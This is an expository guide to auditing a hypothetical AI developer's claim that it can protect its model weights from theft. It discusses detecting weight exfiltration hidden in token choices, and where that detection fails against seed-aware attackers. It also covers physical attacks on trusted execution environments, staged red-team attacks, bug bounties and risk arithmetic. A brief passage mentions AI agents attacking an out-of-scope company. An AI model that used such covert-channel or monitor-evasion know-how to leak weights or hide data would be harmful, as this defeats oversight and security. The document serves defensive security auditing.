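A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model calculates how likely each possible token is, and software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Another computer with the same weights, question and seed should therefore produce almost the same answer. If an attacker has swapped tokens to carry hidden data, some of them won't match the second computer's answer.

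Honest answers don't match perfectly either. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group calculations, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, found that this could affect about 2 per cent of tokens. They proposed sending a random sample of answers to a separate server, which scores how plausible each token is after allowing for rounding. Checking an answer takes less computing power than writing it, because the server can process the whole text at once.

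The researchers tested models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For one of the largest, they calculated that an attacker avoiding detection would be limited to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic's capacity for carrying hidden data. This would make a theft more than 200 times slower. If a company sent out a terabyte of answers a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

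The 200-day estimate is for the full file. Fourteenfold compression would cut it to about two weeks. But Fennmark's million users receive only 30 gigabytes of text a day, and at that volume even the compressed copy would take about 16 months. The 0.5 per cent is also an upper bound, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real leaks to be much slower.

The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1 per cent in its summary but as 0.01 per cent in its list of contributions. The first figure could mean up to 10,000 false alarms for every million honest tokens, and the second about 100. Whether a security team could investigate the alarms depends on which figure is right.

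The paper also left open how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method classed as dangerous. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the 2025 paper. For each setting, they built 1,000 test streams of 250 answers from recorded data. The rule raised an alarm on at least 98 per cent of the honest streams, and on none of the streams from an attacker who didn't know the seed. The result doesn't refute the 0.5 per cent bound, because it shows only the failure of one alarm rule, which the 2025 paper hadn't proposed. But Fennmark couldn't simply install the 2025 method and rely on its alarms.

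The new detector combines evidence across whole answers. It uses honest traffic to estimate how often an answer contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain. It then keeps a score that starts at 1, rises after each answer with such a mismatch and falls after each answer without one. For example, if at most 10 per cent of honest answers have the mismatch, one answer with it can multiply the score by up to 5.5, and one answer without it can at most halve the score. The detector keeps seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200.

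With this threshold, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the detector runs. The guarantee holds only while the questions, model and software stay similar to those used to set up the detector. In the tests, the detector raised no false alarms and caught every stream from an attacker without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers.

It did less well against an attacker who knew the seed and swapped tokens only where rounding could explain the change. It caught every such stream on one model at about 0.026 bits of hidden data per token, but none on another model at 0.030. This poses less of a risk to Fennmark's weights than to its smaller secrets. A million users each receiving ten pages a day would get about 6.7 billion tokens a day in total. At 0.030 bits per token, a compressed copy of the weights would take nearly eight years to leak. A password or an encryption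 key would leak almost immediately, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn about such small secrets.

The method depends on several assumptions that an auditor can check at Fennmark. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker can't tamper with the checking server or the logs and can't predict which answers Fennmark will check. They also exclude physical theft and indirect signals, such as answer timing. If the same administrators run both sets of servers, or if the cloud partner's servers are left out, the check won't stop the people Fennmark worries about most. The auditor can ask an engineer to change a few tokens in some test answers and see whether anyone notices.

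### Letting staff use weights without reading them

Fennmark's researchers work with the weights through software that hinders copying, as RAND's SL3 benchmark recommends. A researcher might use it to run the model on a thousand questions or to measure how strongly one part of the model reacts to a certain word. The software runs these tasks on a protected server and returns only the results.

The protection depends on what counts as a result. If a researcher can adapt the model to a new task and download the adapted version, the download is a usable copy of the weights. If researchers can run their own programs on the protected server, one of those programs might write the weights into its output. Researchers who study how models work internally need to see some internal numbers, so Fennmark can't ban outputs that contain them.

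Small results can also add up. Suppose Fennmark limits each result to 1 megabyte. Someone who could get a different piece of a compressed copy with every request would need 72,000 requests, which a program could make in 20 hours at one per second. The auditor should check whether Fennmark also limits the total each person can receive, and whether that limit applies across all of a person's activity or resets with each new project.

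The auditor can have a researcher with normal access request an entire layer of a harmless test model, then request the same layer in small pieces. Both attempts should fail or raise an alert. The auditor should also list everyone who can reach the server without going through the software, including its administrators.

### Trusted execution environments

A company can encrypt weights on disk and in transit between machines, but a processor normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator of the machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps data encrypted everywhere outside it, including in the computer's main memory. The people who run the machine can start or stop the program inside, but they shouldn't be able to see its data.

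This could help Fennmark at its cloud partner, where the technician controls the machines but does not need to read the weights. The processor can produce an attestation, a statement signed with a secret key held in the chip. The attestation contains a hash of the software that started inside the protected area and the chip's configuration details. Before Fennmark sends the key that decrypts the weights, its system can check the signature and confirm that the hash matches the approved software.

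A valid attestation is good evidence that a genuine chip started the approved software with the approved settings. But the attestation will still be valid if the approved software has a bug that lets an attacker read the weights. It also doesn't normally show where the chip is or who has physical access to it.

In 2025, academic researchers published several physical attacks on these environments, including one called TEE.fail. They attached a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered secrets that the hardware was supposed to protect. These sometimes included the keys that sign attestations, which an attacker could use to make an unprotected machine look genuine. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, consider such physical attacks outside the scope of the protection.

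A cloud partner's technician who can only log in remotely therefore faces a serious extra barrier, but one who can open a server unnoticed may get round it, especially with equipment and instructions from a gang. The attack still takes skill and time, and the profile in an earlier section assumes that employees don't want to be caught. The auditor should count the environment as a barrier against a technician with physical access only if the partner also has strong physical controls, such as locked racks, two people for every repair and an alarm when someone opens a server.

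The auditor can test part of the arrangement directly. An engineer changes one harmless line of the approved software, then requests a decryption key to a dummy file from Fennmark's system. The system should refuse the request. It should also refuse if the chip is running in a test mode that turns off some protections, or has old internal software with a known flaw. The auditor must also check that the protected area includes the AI processors, which do most of the computation. If it covers only the main processor, the weights may lose their protection on the way to the AI processors.

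In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Confidential computing for weights, code and data ranked fourth in importance. The ranking shows that experts think companies should adopt it, but does not measure how well any existing system resists theft.

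### Secure weight modules

A tamper-proof secure weight module, specialised hardware to protect weights against theft or misuse, came eighth in the same ranking. Banks and cloud companies already protect encryption keys with similar devices called hardware security modules, which calculate with a key but never release it. Some erase the key if anyone opens the case.

Weights are much harder to protect this way. An encryption key is tiny, and a module may use it for only a fraction of a second at a time, but Fennmark's processors have to read a terabyte of weights continually while the model answers customers. A module would have to contain those processors or send them the weights over a very fast protected connection. It would also have to withstand an attacker with tools and time, while letting engineers cool and repair it and update the model.

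Gekker and colleagues list the module as something for the field to design and build. Neither the module nor confidential computing is among the six priorities that their experts rated most cost-effective. An auditor in 2028 should treat any product sold under this name as new, and ask who has tried to break into it, with what equipment and for how long. If Fennmark does not plan to install one until 2029, the module does not support a claim about 2028.

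## Testing the defences with staged attacks

So far, the auditor has mostly tested Fennmark's safeguards one at a time. A thief would look for gaps between them, such as an old login that still opens a system nobody thought was connected to the weights. In a red-team exercise, authorised testers start with the access a real attacker might have and try to get a copy of the weights out of the company, while the defenders work as usual.

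### How financial regulators stage attacks

Financial regulators have published detailed rules for staged attacks. The Bank of England has run its CBEST programme since 2014, and the European Central Bank (ECB) has a similar framework, TIBER-EU. EU law requires financial companies selected by regulators to undergo such a test at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025).

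The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* divides a test into four stages. A whole test takes nine to twelve months on average, though the durations in the guide are approximate.

| Stage | Rough length | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 6 weeks | The company and the regulator agree on the systems to attack, and the company hires two outside firms |
| Threat intelligence | 10 weeks | One firm studies likely attackers and writes scenarios |
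| Penetration testing | 14 weeks | The other firm attacks the company's live systems |
| Closure | 4 weeks | The company and the regulator agree on repairs |

The threat intelligence firm works out who might attack, how they usually operate and what they could learn about the company, such as leaked passwords or an exposed server. It then writes scenarios based on real attacks. The testers get a set of "flags" to reach, based on each attacker's goals. Without this stage, the testers might use the techniques they know best. If the intelligence firm finds a serious flaw, it must tell the company immediately. The company can fix the flaw, and the testers can then simulate it so that the warning doesn't put them at a disadvantage.

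Much of this would suit Fennmark. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is open to companies of any size, including those outside finance. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), which covers 13 tests, lists compromised suppliers, deception of staff and malicious insiders as the most frequent scenarios. Any of the three could give an attacker access to Fennmark's weights. The Bank also reported weaknesses in detecting data theft and found that some help desks did little to check who was calling.

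Other parts of TIBER-EU need changes. It requires at least three scenarios, together covering disruption of a service, corruption of data and theft of confidential information. Fennmark's claim concerns only theft, so every scenario should end with a copy of the weights leaving the company. Investigators have confirmed few losses of weights, so the intelligence firm would have to rely partly on thefts of other files, such as the source code that Lapsus$ took. Three years between tests is also too long for a company that may replace its main model several times in that period.

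Fennmark also has no equivalent of the financial regulator, which agrees the scope, reads draft reports and follows up on repairs. The auditor could do this work, but only if Fennmark grants it the powers in the contract. A legal requirement would not guarantee a good test either. Richter and Wellischowitsch (2025) warn in *Biases in Threat-Led Penetration Testing* that the EU's tests could become a formality now that they are mandatory.

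AI developers would find it harder to share lessons, too. The Bank publishes combined findings without naming the companies, but there are so few frontier AI developers that readers of a similar report might guess which one had a particular weakness.

### Planning an attack on Fennmark

The exercise should imitate the attackers in Fennmark's claim. At the upper end of RAND's class OC3, that means a ten-person gang working for several months. TIBER-EU requires the attack itself to last at least twelve weeks. In that time, four testers would put in 48 person-weeks and would have to obey the law, while ten criminals working for four months would put in about 170 person-weeks.

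Both frameworks partly make up for this with "leg-ups", which help testers past an obstacle. If the testers haven't obtained a login by week five, for example, Fennmark can give them one so they spend the remaining time on the next barrier. A leg-up should stand in for something a real attacker could have achieved with more time. The final report has to list every leg-up, or readers may think the testers got in without help.

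Fennmark's exercise could use three starting positions:

| Starting position | What the testers receive | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Nothing at first | Can a gang get from the internet to the weights? |
| Stolen employee account | A researcher's laptop and login | What can a thief do after deceiving one employee? |
| Cooperating insider | Help from a technician at the cloud partner | What could a bribed technician take? |

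The last two save time and test defences that an outsider might never reach. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* recommends simulating highly privileged insiders because companies may have fewer defences inside the network than at its edge.

TIBER-EU forbids testers from bribing, threatening or blackmailing employees, so the technician has to be a volunteer. The exercise can show what a bribed technician could do, but not how likely a technician is to accept a bribe. The technician should use their normal account and computer, because an account created for the test might attract attention.

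Fennmark can give the testers a harmless marked file to steal, with the same permissions, encryption and alarms as the real weights. A 72-gigabyte file like the one in the egress test would do. The testers should not copy the real weights, because that would create another copy for a thief to find. To test a running model, Fennmark could use an openly published one and change a few of its numbers so that Fennmark can recognise a stolen copy.

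The testers also have to prove that they took the whole file. The auditor can choose 100 small pieces at random and ask for their contents. If the testers had only 90 per cent of the file, their chance of having all 100 pieces would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent.

Breaking into a computer without permission is usually a crime, even for a good purpose. The Bank of England tells testers to make sure they have permission for every system they attack, to avoid breaching the UK's Computer Misuse Act. Fennmark cannot give permission for its cloud partner's systems. If the partner refuses, the testers must leave those systems alone and the auditor must report them as untested.

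The contract should also tell the testers to stop and call Fennmark's contact if they:

- gain the ability to open the real weights;
- find signs of a real intruder;
- might interrupt the service to customers;
- reach a system outside the agreed scope.

Fennmark needs the power to halt the exercise at any time, as companies can under both frameworks. The auditor should record each halt and the reason for it, because Fennmark could misuse this power to stop testers who are about to succeed.

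Afterwards, the testers must remove their tools, because a real thief could use a forgotten one to get in. Fennmark must also change any passwords the testers obtained. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance for defenders calls for a list of anything the testers left behind, noting whether the testers had told the defenders about it.

### Who may know about the exercise

Only a small control group inside the company should know that the attack is staged. The Bank of England recommends filling this group with senior people at the top of the chain for reporting security incidents, usually with just one expert for each system under attack. The senior members can then step in before the defenders call the police or shut down a service. At Fennmark, the group might also need one person from the cloud partner.

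Warning staff about a staged attack would change the result. In the earlier alarm test, 95 minutes passed before an analyst opened the alert. An analyst who expected an attack that night might have opened it in five. The exercise would then measure how Fennmark responds when it is prepared, but a real thief would give no notice. Staff might also tighten settings for the test and relax them afterwards.

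Under CBEST, warning the security team counts as manipulating the test, as does leaving vulnerable systems out of scope or pressing testers for a favourable result. Testers who suspect manipulation must report it to the regulator. The Bank of England waits until after the attack to assess the company's threat intelligence team, because the questions might reveal that a test is under way.

Fennmark's staff will know when the auditor is coming, so the attack should take place at another time. To have results by March 2028, Fennmark would need to start preparing in spring 2027.

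If a defender catches the testers and realises that the attack is staged, TIBER-EU lets the control group propose a way to continue in secret, such as asking the defender to tell nobody. As a last resort, the testers and defenders can work together openly. They may still find weaknesses, but detection times after that point no longer show how Fennmark would respond to a thief.

### What to record besides success

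Neither framework treats a test as a pass or a fail. The Bank of England counted 469 successful attack tactics in the 2025 tests, or about 36 per test, so a plain "yes" or "no" would leave out most of what the testers learned. Suppose Fennmark's exercise produces these results:

| | Outsider | Stolen employee account | Cooperating technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest point reached | A staff laptop; after a leg-up, the gateway to the cluster | A list of the files that hold weights | 9 of the marked file's 72 gigabytes copied out |
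| Time to detection | 4 days | 6 hours | 35 minutes |
| Time from detection to containment | 7 days | 1 hour | 85 minutes |
| Barriers never tested | Permission to read the weights; egress limit | Second person's approval; egress limit | Searches for disks at the exit |

Time to detection should run from the testers' first hostile action until a person recognises an attack, so an unread alert doesn't count. Containment comes when the testers lose all access, which may be later than the defenders think. In the outsider scenario, the defenders disconnected the laptop within an hour and closed the case, but the testers had a second account that worked for another week.

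Banks have had similar trouble. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* reports that some companies could not contain the testers even after detecting them. Poor communication arrangements could also let an intruder watch the defenders coordinate their response. Fennmark's defenders should therefore have a way to talk that doesn't depend on the company's ordinary email and chat.

The technician's result depends heavily on the egress limit. At 10 megabits per second, 9 gigabytes left in the two hours before the defenders cut the connection. At 1 gigabit per second, the whole marked file would have left in under ten minutes, before anyone noticed. Without the limit, Fennmark's response would have been too slow to stop the theft.

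The row of untested barriers prevents the common mistake of drawing conclusions about barriers that an attack didn't test. The outsider never got far enough to try the egress limit, so Fennmark can't use that scenario as evidence that the limit works. If the testers had been given access past the gateway and then copied the file, the result would show that the remaining barriers were weak, but not that an outsider could get past the gateway without help.

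The testers should log everything they do. Under TIBER-EU, their report is due within four weeks of the attack and lists the flags they reached, the flags they missed and any leg-ups they received. The defenders then compare the testers' actions with their own logs and submit their own report within ten weeks of the attack. Both teams go through the attack step by step and discuss what the testers could have done with more time. That discussion is weaker evidence than an actual attempt, but it can help the auditor decide which untested barrier to examine next.

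### Giving the testers current AI models

In Fennmark's attacker profiles, criminals use AI, so testers who don't use it would imitate a weaker attacker. AI may also help a small team make up for having little time.

The testers should have models at least as capable as the ones criminals are likely to have during the period the claim covers. Openly published models have recently trailed the best closed ones by several months, so a leading closed model from late 2027 is a reasonable stand-in for what criminals might use in 2028. The testers also need a version that will help with authorised attacks, because refusals could make Fennmark look safer than it is against criminals whose models don't refuse.

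An AI agent could attack the wrong company, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Network equipment should block every address outside the agreed scope, because written instructions to the agent are not enough. A person should approve any step that could change or delete data. Fennmark also needs a switch that disconnects the agent immediately and a complete log of its commands.

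Testers who use a model on a rival developer's servers also risk giving that rival a detailed account of Fennmark's weaknesses. They could avoid this by using Fennmark's own model or running an openly published one on their own machines, though either may be less capable. A contract that forbids the rival from keeping the data is a weaker protection.

AI agents can also make thousands of noisy attempts that a careful human would avoid. Testers should run fast, AI-led attacks separately from slow, human-led ones, because an alarm that catches the first kind may miss the second. They should record which model they used and when, so that if a much better one comes out, they can repeat only the attack steps that failed.

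### What failed attacks can establish

If testers make five independent attempts to steal the marked file and all five fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, five failures in a row would happen about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

After *n* failures, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3 divided by *n* when *n* is large. The last column applies each limit to the ten serious attempts a year assumed in Fennmark's claim.

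| Independent attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate | Chance that at least one of ten thieves succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | About 10% | 63% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5% |

These are upper limits, so the true rate could be far lower. But Fennmark's claim allows only about a 0.5 per cent chance of success per attempt. Supporting that figure by testing alone would require about 600 failed attempts, which would take one team nearly 140 years at twelve weeks per attempt.

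A success is much more informative. If the true chance of success were 0.5 per cent per attempt, five attempts would produce at least one success only about 2.5 per cent of the time. A single unaided theft of the marked file would therefore be strong evidence against Fennmark's claim, provided the testers stayed within OC3 resources.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true when one team makes them all. Suppose Fennmark's only weakness is in its cloud management software, and 30 per cent of skilled teams can always exploit it while the rest never can. The chance that five randomly chosen teams all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. If one randomly chosen team makes all five attempts, the chance that they all fail is 70 per cent, the same as for a single attempt, and the auditor would learn nothing more from another 25 attempts by that team.

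Real teams learn between attempts, so the example exaggerates. But a team still brings the same skills, tools and assumptions to each attempt, and the attempts may take place in the same month against the same staff and software. The Bank of England strongly encourages companies to change testing firms between exercises, partly to get different methods. Fennmark could give two firms the same starting position without letting them share information.

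The same problem affects AI agents. A thousand runs of one model may all miss the same flaw, so the auditor should not count them as 1,000 independent attempts in the formula. Using different models and human teams would help, although nobody can say exactly how many independent attempts they amount to.

### Bug bounties

Bug bounty programmes, such as the one that paid Hacktron, can run all year and attract people with varied skills and tools, which partly makes up for the limits of a single red team. They also produce a useful record of how quickly the company fixes reported flaws.

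A lack of reports is hard to interpret because the company usually doesn't know how many people tried. If nobody reports a route to Fennmark's weights in 2027, hundreds of skilled researchers may have failed to find one, or none may have looked. The size of the reward also affects the number of reports, because someone willing to break the law might find a better offer elsewhere. OpenAI paid Hacktron less than some criminals have paid for a week's access to a phone company's systems.

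The rules can also exclude the routes a thief is most likely to use. Fennmark might have good reasons for each of these exclusions:

| Exclusion | Reason | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | It protects employees from constant tricks | Whether a caller can get a password from the help desk |
| Suppliers' systems | Fennmark can't give permission to attack them | Routes through the cloud partner |
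| Entering buildings | Somebody could get hurt | Whether a thief can carry out a disk |
| Going further after finding a flaw | It protects customers' data | Whether the flaw leads to the weights |
| Entries from staff and contractors | They could create flaws and collect the reward | What an insider could take |

The auditor should compare these rules with each attack path and mark the first step they forbid. They forbid the very first step of the technician's path, which starts with an insider at a supplier, so a year without reports provides no evidence about that path. A rule against testing suppliers' products might have kept Hacktron away from OpenAI's forum software, but it would not have stopped a criminal.

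Fennmark could make its bounty more useful by getting suppliers' permission to include their systems and offering a large reward for the marked file. It could also ask researchers to register and report how many hours they spent on each system. If nobody claimed the reward, the auditor would then have at least a rough idea of how hard people had tried.

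## Weighing the evidence and reaching a verdict

By the end of March 2028, Fennmark's auditor has an inventory of copies, results from dozens of tests, a red-team report and a year of logs. Suppose these are the main findings:

- The searches for unlisted copies found only one, a serving copy with all the usual protections.
- Two people approved every ordinary reading of the weights. However, an engineer can open the files alone through an emergency account, and Fennmark reviews its use only on weekday mornings.
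- The egress limit held transfers from Fennmark's cluster to 10 megabits per second, but a 72-gigabyte test file left over 16 hours without setting off an alarm.
- Testers playing an outside gang reached the gateway to the cluster, and only with help. A cooperating technician at the cloud partner sent out 9 of the marked file's 72 gigabytes before the defenders cut the connection.
- The partner has no logs for 17 days in October 2027.

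The auditor has to assess each attacker profile separately, because each attacker meets only some of the defences. An engineer with the emergency account, for example, is already past the login system that the gang would have to get through. An auditor who averaged these findings would miss such differences and probably call Fennmark's security good. For each profile, the auditor asks which obstacles that attacker would meet and what evidence shows that they would hold.

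### What each kind of evidence could have revealed

An auditor can judge a piece of evidence by asking how likely it would be to look different if the defence were weak. Companies write that they take security seriously whether their security is good or bad, so that statement doesn't help an auditor tell them apart. The table ranks five kinds of evidence by this test, from most to least revealing.

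| Evidence | What it could reveal about a weak defence | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staged attack | A working route past several barriers, or a slow response | Anything beyond the point the testers reached |
| Tested control | A safeguard that is absent, switched off or easy to get round | Gaps between safeguards |
| Incident history | Weaknesses that somebody has already used, if the company noticed | Quiet thefts, and weaknesses nobody has used yet |
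| Documents | Missing rules, contradictions, systems with no owner | Rules that staff ignore |
| Company statements | Very little | Almost everything |

The order can change in a particular case. The testers who played the gang never reached the egress limit, so a simple test with a harmless file is better evidence about that limit than their attack. A company's statement also deserves more weight when it is embarrassing. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders. The company had little reason to admit this unless it believed it was true.

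Another Anthropic disclosure shows how little an auditor may learn from documents. For eleven months, the company overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests and answers, and it had to revise an earlier risk estimate, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The gap affected 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It had nothing to do with weight theft, but an auditor who only read the company's policies during that time could easily have missed it. Sending a harmless test request through a contractor's account might have revealed it the same day.

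Outsiders' ratings are also hard to use as evidence. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, but Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* had called frontier companies "broadly equivalent" to that level. None of these accounts describes tests that would show whether the companies reach SL3 or just miss it, and any claim that they can stop criminals and insiders from stealing model weights depends on the answer.

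### A record without known thefts

Fennmark might argue that nobody has ever stolen its weights. No thefts have been confirmed at other developers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including one of Microsoft's email systems.

A clean record is good evidence only if somebody would have noticed a theft. In the earlier example of ten developers over three years, a true risk of 5 per cent a year left about a 21 per cent chance of a clean record, provided every theft was detected. If only one theft in five was detected, that chance would rise to 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent. At the same detection rate, even a true risk of 20 per cent a year, four times Fennmark's limit, would leave about a 29 per cent chance of a clean record.

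RAND's warning that many attacks stay hidden applies mainly to states. For non-state attackers, how strongly a lack of known thefts suggests that none occurred depends on what the thief wants. An extortion gang has to announce its theft to get paid, so the absence of a ransom demand is fairly good evidence that no such gang has succeeded. It is weaker evidence against theft by a rival firm, or by a technician who sold a copy to one, because both would keep quiet.

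The auditor can use the other tests to judge how much Fennmark would have noticed. The defenders detected all three staged attacks but missed the slow transfer of the test file. Fennmark's clean record is therefore weak evidence that nobody stole the weights slowly, and it provides no evidence about the partner's 17 days without logs.

### How far a failed attack changes the odds

A failed staged attack should make the auditor more confident in Fennmark, and a short calculation with illustrative inputs shows by how much.

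The auditor starts with even odds that the attacker defined in the claim could succeed, so among 100 companies like Fennmark, 50 would have a serious weakness and 50 wouldn't. Each company undergoes an exercise that has a 60 per cent chance of exposing a serious weakness if there is one. The testers would find one at 30 of the 50 weak companies, and find none at the other 20 or at the 50 sound companies. Of the 70 companies where the testers found none, 20 would be weak, or about 29 per cent.

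If the exercise has only a 20 per cent chance of exposing a weakness, the testers miss 40 of the 50 weak companies. They also find nothing at the 50 strong companies, so 40 of the 90 companies where they find nothing are weak. After months of testing without finding a weakness, the auditor's estimate of the chance that a company is weak falls only from 50 to about 44 per cent.

The starting estimate matters as well:

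| Auditor's estimate before the exercise | After a failed exercise with a 60% chance of exposing a weakness | After one with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 76% |
| 50% | 29% | 44% |
| 10% | 4% | 8% |

The auditor can roughly estimate an exercise's power by comparing its findings with those of other tests. If the auditor's own checks found ten serious weaknesses, and the testers, who didn't know about them, found six of the ten, the estimate is about 60 per cent. This is probably too high, because both teams are more likely to find the easy weaknesses. The exercise's power is zero for any barrier the testers never reached.

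A second, independent exercise with the same power would lower the 29 per cent to about 14 per cent. A repeat by the same team would not be independent.

These figures are the chance that an attacker *could* succeed, while Fennmark's claim is about whether one *will* succeed during 2028. Suppose that, if a weakness exists, there is a 30 per cent chance that some attacker finds and uses it that year. After one failed exercise, the chance of theft is then 0.29 × 0.3, or about 9 per cent, which is above Fennmark's limit of 5 per cent. After two independent failed exercises, it is about 4 per cent.

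### Adding up the attack paths

A thief has many ways to reach the weights, so small risks add up. Suppose the auditor identifies ten paths and gives each a 2 per cent chance of leading to a theft in a year. If the paths are independent, the chance that at least one leads to a theft is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. Each path could look safe while the company's total risk is more than three times the limit in Fennmark's claim.

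Fennmark's paths are not independent, because several rely on the same identity system. The table shows how much this could matter, again with illustrative inputs:

| Assumption about the ten paths | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Each has its own 2% risk | 18% |
| Each has a 2% risk, of which 1.5 points come from one shared system | 6% |
| Each has a 2% risk, all of it from one shared system | 2% |
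| Each has its own 2% risk, and there is also a 5% chance that a shared system fails and opens all ten | 22% |

Shared dependencies make the simple sum too high if the 2 per cent for each path already includes the risk from the shared system, because the sum then counts the same event ten times. The sum is too low if the auditor assumed that the identity system works when assessing each path, and so left out the risk that it fails.

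The auditor should therefore estimate the risk to each shared system first, and then the risk that remains on each path if that system is not breached. Fennmark can also use these estimates to decide where to spend its money. In the second row, removing one of the ten paths would lower the total risk from 6.4 to 5.9 per cent, while securing the shared system would lower it to about 5 per cent.

### The dispute over numbers

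Some assessors want companies to quantify their security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a developer's promise to make theft of its weights "extremely difficult for non-state actors". It scored the developer zero on whether it had set measurable thresholds for containing its models. The main argument for numbers is that they expose assumptions. Without them, two people can agree that theft is "extremely difficult" when one means a 10 per cent chance a year and the other means one in a thousand.

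RAND's expert scores had the same benefit because RAND defined success before the experts estimated its likelihood. Breaking into a random company device didn't count unless it helped the attacker get closer to the weights. The attacker also had to be willing to attempt the attack, given the cost and the risk. Readers who disagree with a score can check whether they disagree about the attack or about the definition.

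Critics reply that a number can make a guess look like a measurement. An engineer can estimate how often a disk fails by counting failures among thousands of similar disks, but nobody has a comparable record of attempts to steal frontier weights. Thieves also react to defences. If Fennmark blocks fast transfers, the thief sends data slowly, and last year's success rate no longer applies. A board may also be less likely to ask where a figure as precise as 4.1 per cent came from.

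The critics are right about precision, but leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the guesses. An auditor who writes that the risk is "acceptable" has still guessed how likely attackers are to find a weakness, but readers can no longer see the guess. Broad bands, such as the 20-point steps in RAND's scores, are a partial solution. They are useful for comparing attackers but too wide to confirm Fennmark's claim of at most about 0.5 per cent per attempt.

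A sensible compromise is to use the calculations to find which guesses matter. In the example of the failed exercise, the chance of theft was about 9 per cent. Halving the guess about attackers, from 30 to 15 per cent, lowers the chance of theft to about 4 per cent and reverses the conclusion. No test measured that guess, so the auditor should not base a favourable verdict on it. Readers can rely more on a conclusion that stays the same when the auditor halves or doubles each input.

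### An assurance case for Fennmark

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and states the assumptions behind that link. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through a hypothetical case for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of harm from novel cyberattacks. It calls doubts that would undermine the argument "defeaters" and acknowledges that its own example is incomplete because some remain.

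The paper describes three kinds of step, and each can go wrong at Fennmark:

- **Decomposition** splits a claim into smaller ones. Fennmark can argue that its weights are safe because each attack path is closed, but only if the list of paths is complete.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim with one that is easier to test. The auditor tests whether a technician can take a marked file, which is useful only if the file has the same protection as the weights.
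- **Evidence incorporation** connects a test result to a claim. The access log supports the claim that two people approved every reading only if nobody could have deleted entries.

An argument may also rely on an outside theory, such as the idea that a company with all of RAND's SL3 controls can stop an OC3 attacker. The paper says the argument must then show that the theory is appropriate and that the company has applied it soundly.

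Fennmark's main claim is that there is less than a 5 per cent chance during 2028 that an attacker within OC3 will obtain a usable copy of its weights. The auditor divides it into five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unprotected copy exists outside the inventory | Storage logs, access rights and bills revealed one extra copy, with full protection | A forgotten copy would leave a trace in these records | A machine that was never connected to central storage might leave none |
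| An outside gang cannot take a copy | Testers needed help to reach the gateway | Criminals in 2028 will have no better tools than the testers had in 2027 | Three of the four barriers rely on one identity system, which nobody attacked directly |
| No employee can take a copy alone | Two people approved every ordinary reading | Nobody can open the weights any other way | The emergency account lets one engineer do so |
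| No technician at the partner can take a copy alone | Defenders stopped the volunteer after 9 gigabytes | A real thief would be as easy to notice | Nobody tested a slower transfer or a disk carried out of the building |
| A gang that has bribed a technician cannot take a copy | The same exercise | The gang adds little to the technician's access | It could supply equipment, instructions and a way to hide the transfer |

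The auditor should write down the objections before deciding on a verdict and ask someone outside the team to add to them. Fennmark should also see the draft, because it may know of a safeguard the auditor missed. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends letting companies correct factual errors and add evidence at fixed points, and recording their responses so readers can see how the auditor dealt with them.

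The auditor can answer the first objection by walking through Fennmark's offices and checking machines not connected to central storage. The objections about the emergency account and the technician are more serious, because they describe things somebody could do now.

### Four possible verdicts

A simple pass or fail would hide the difference between a company with a known weakness and one that the auditor couldn't examine properly. Four categories cover most cases:

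| Verdict | When the auditor gives it |
|---|---|
| Supported | Direct evidence covers every attack path, and no remaining objection is likely to push the risk above the limit |
| Supported with stated exceptions | The same, apart from specific gaps that readers can weigh for themselves |
| Not supported | The auditor saw enough to judge, and the evidence contradicts the claim or falls short of it |
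| Not determinable | The auditor couldn't get the evidence needed to judge |

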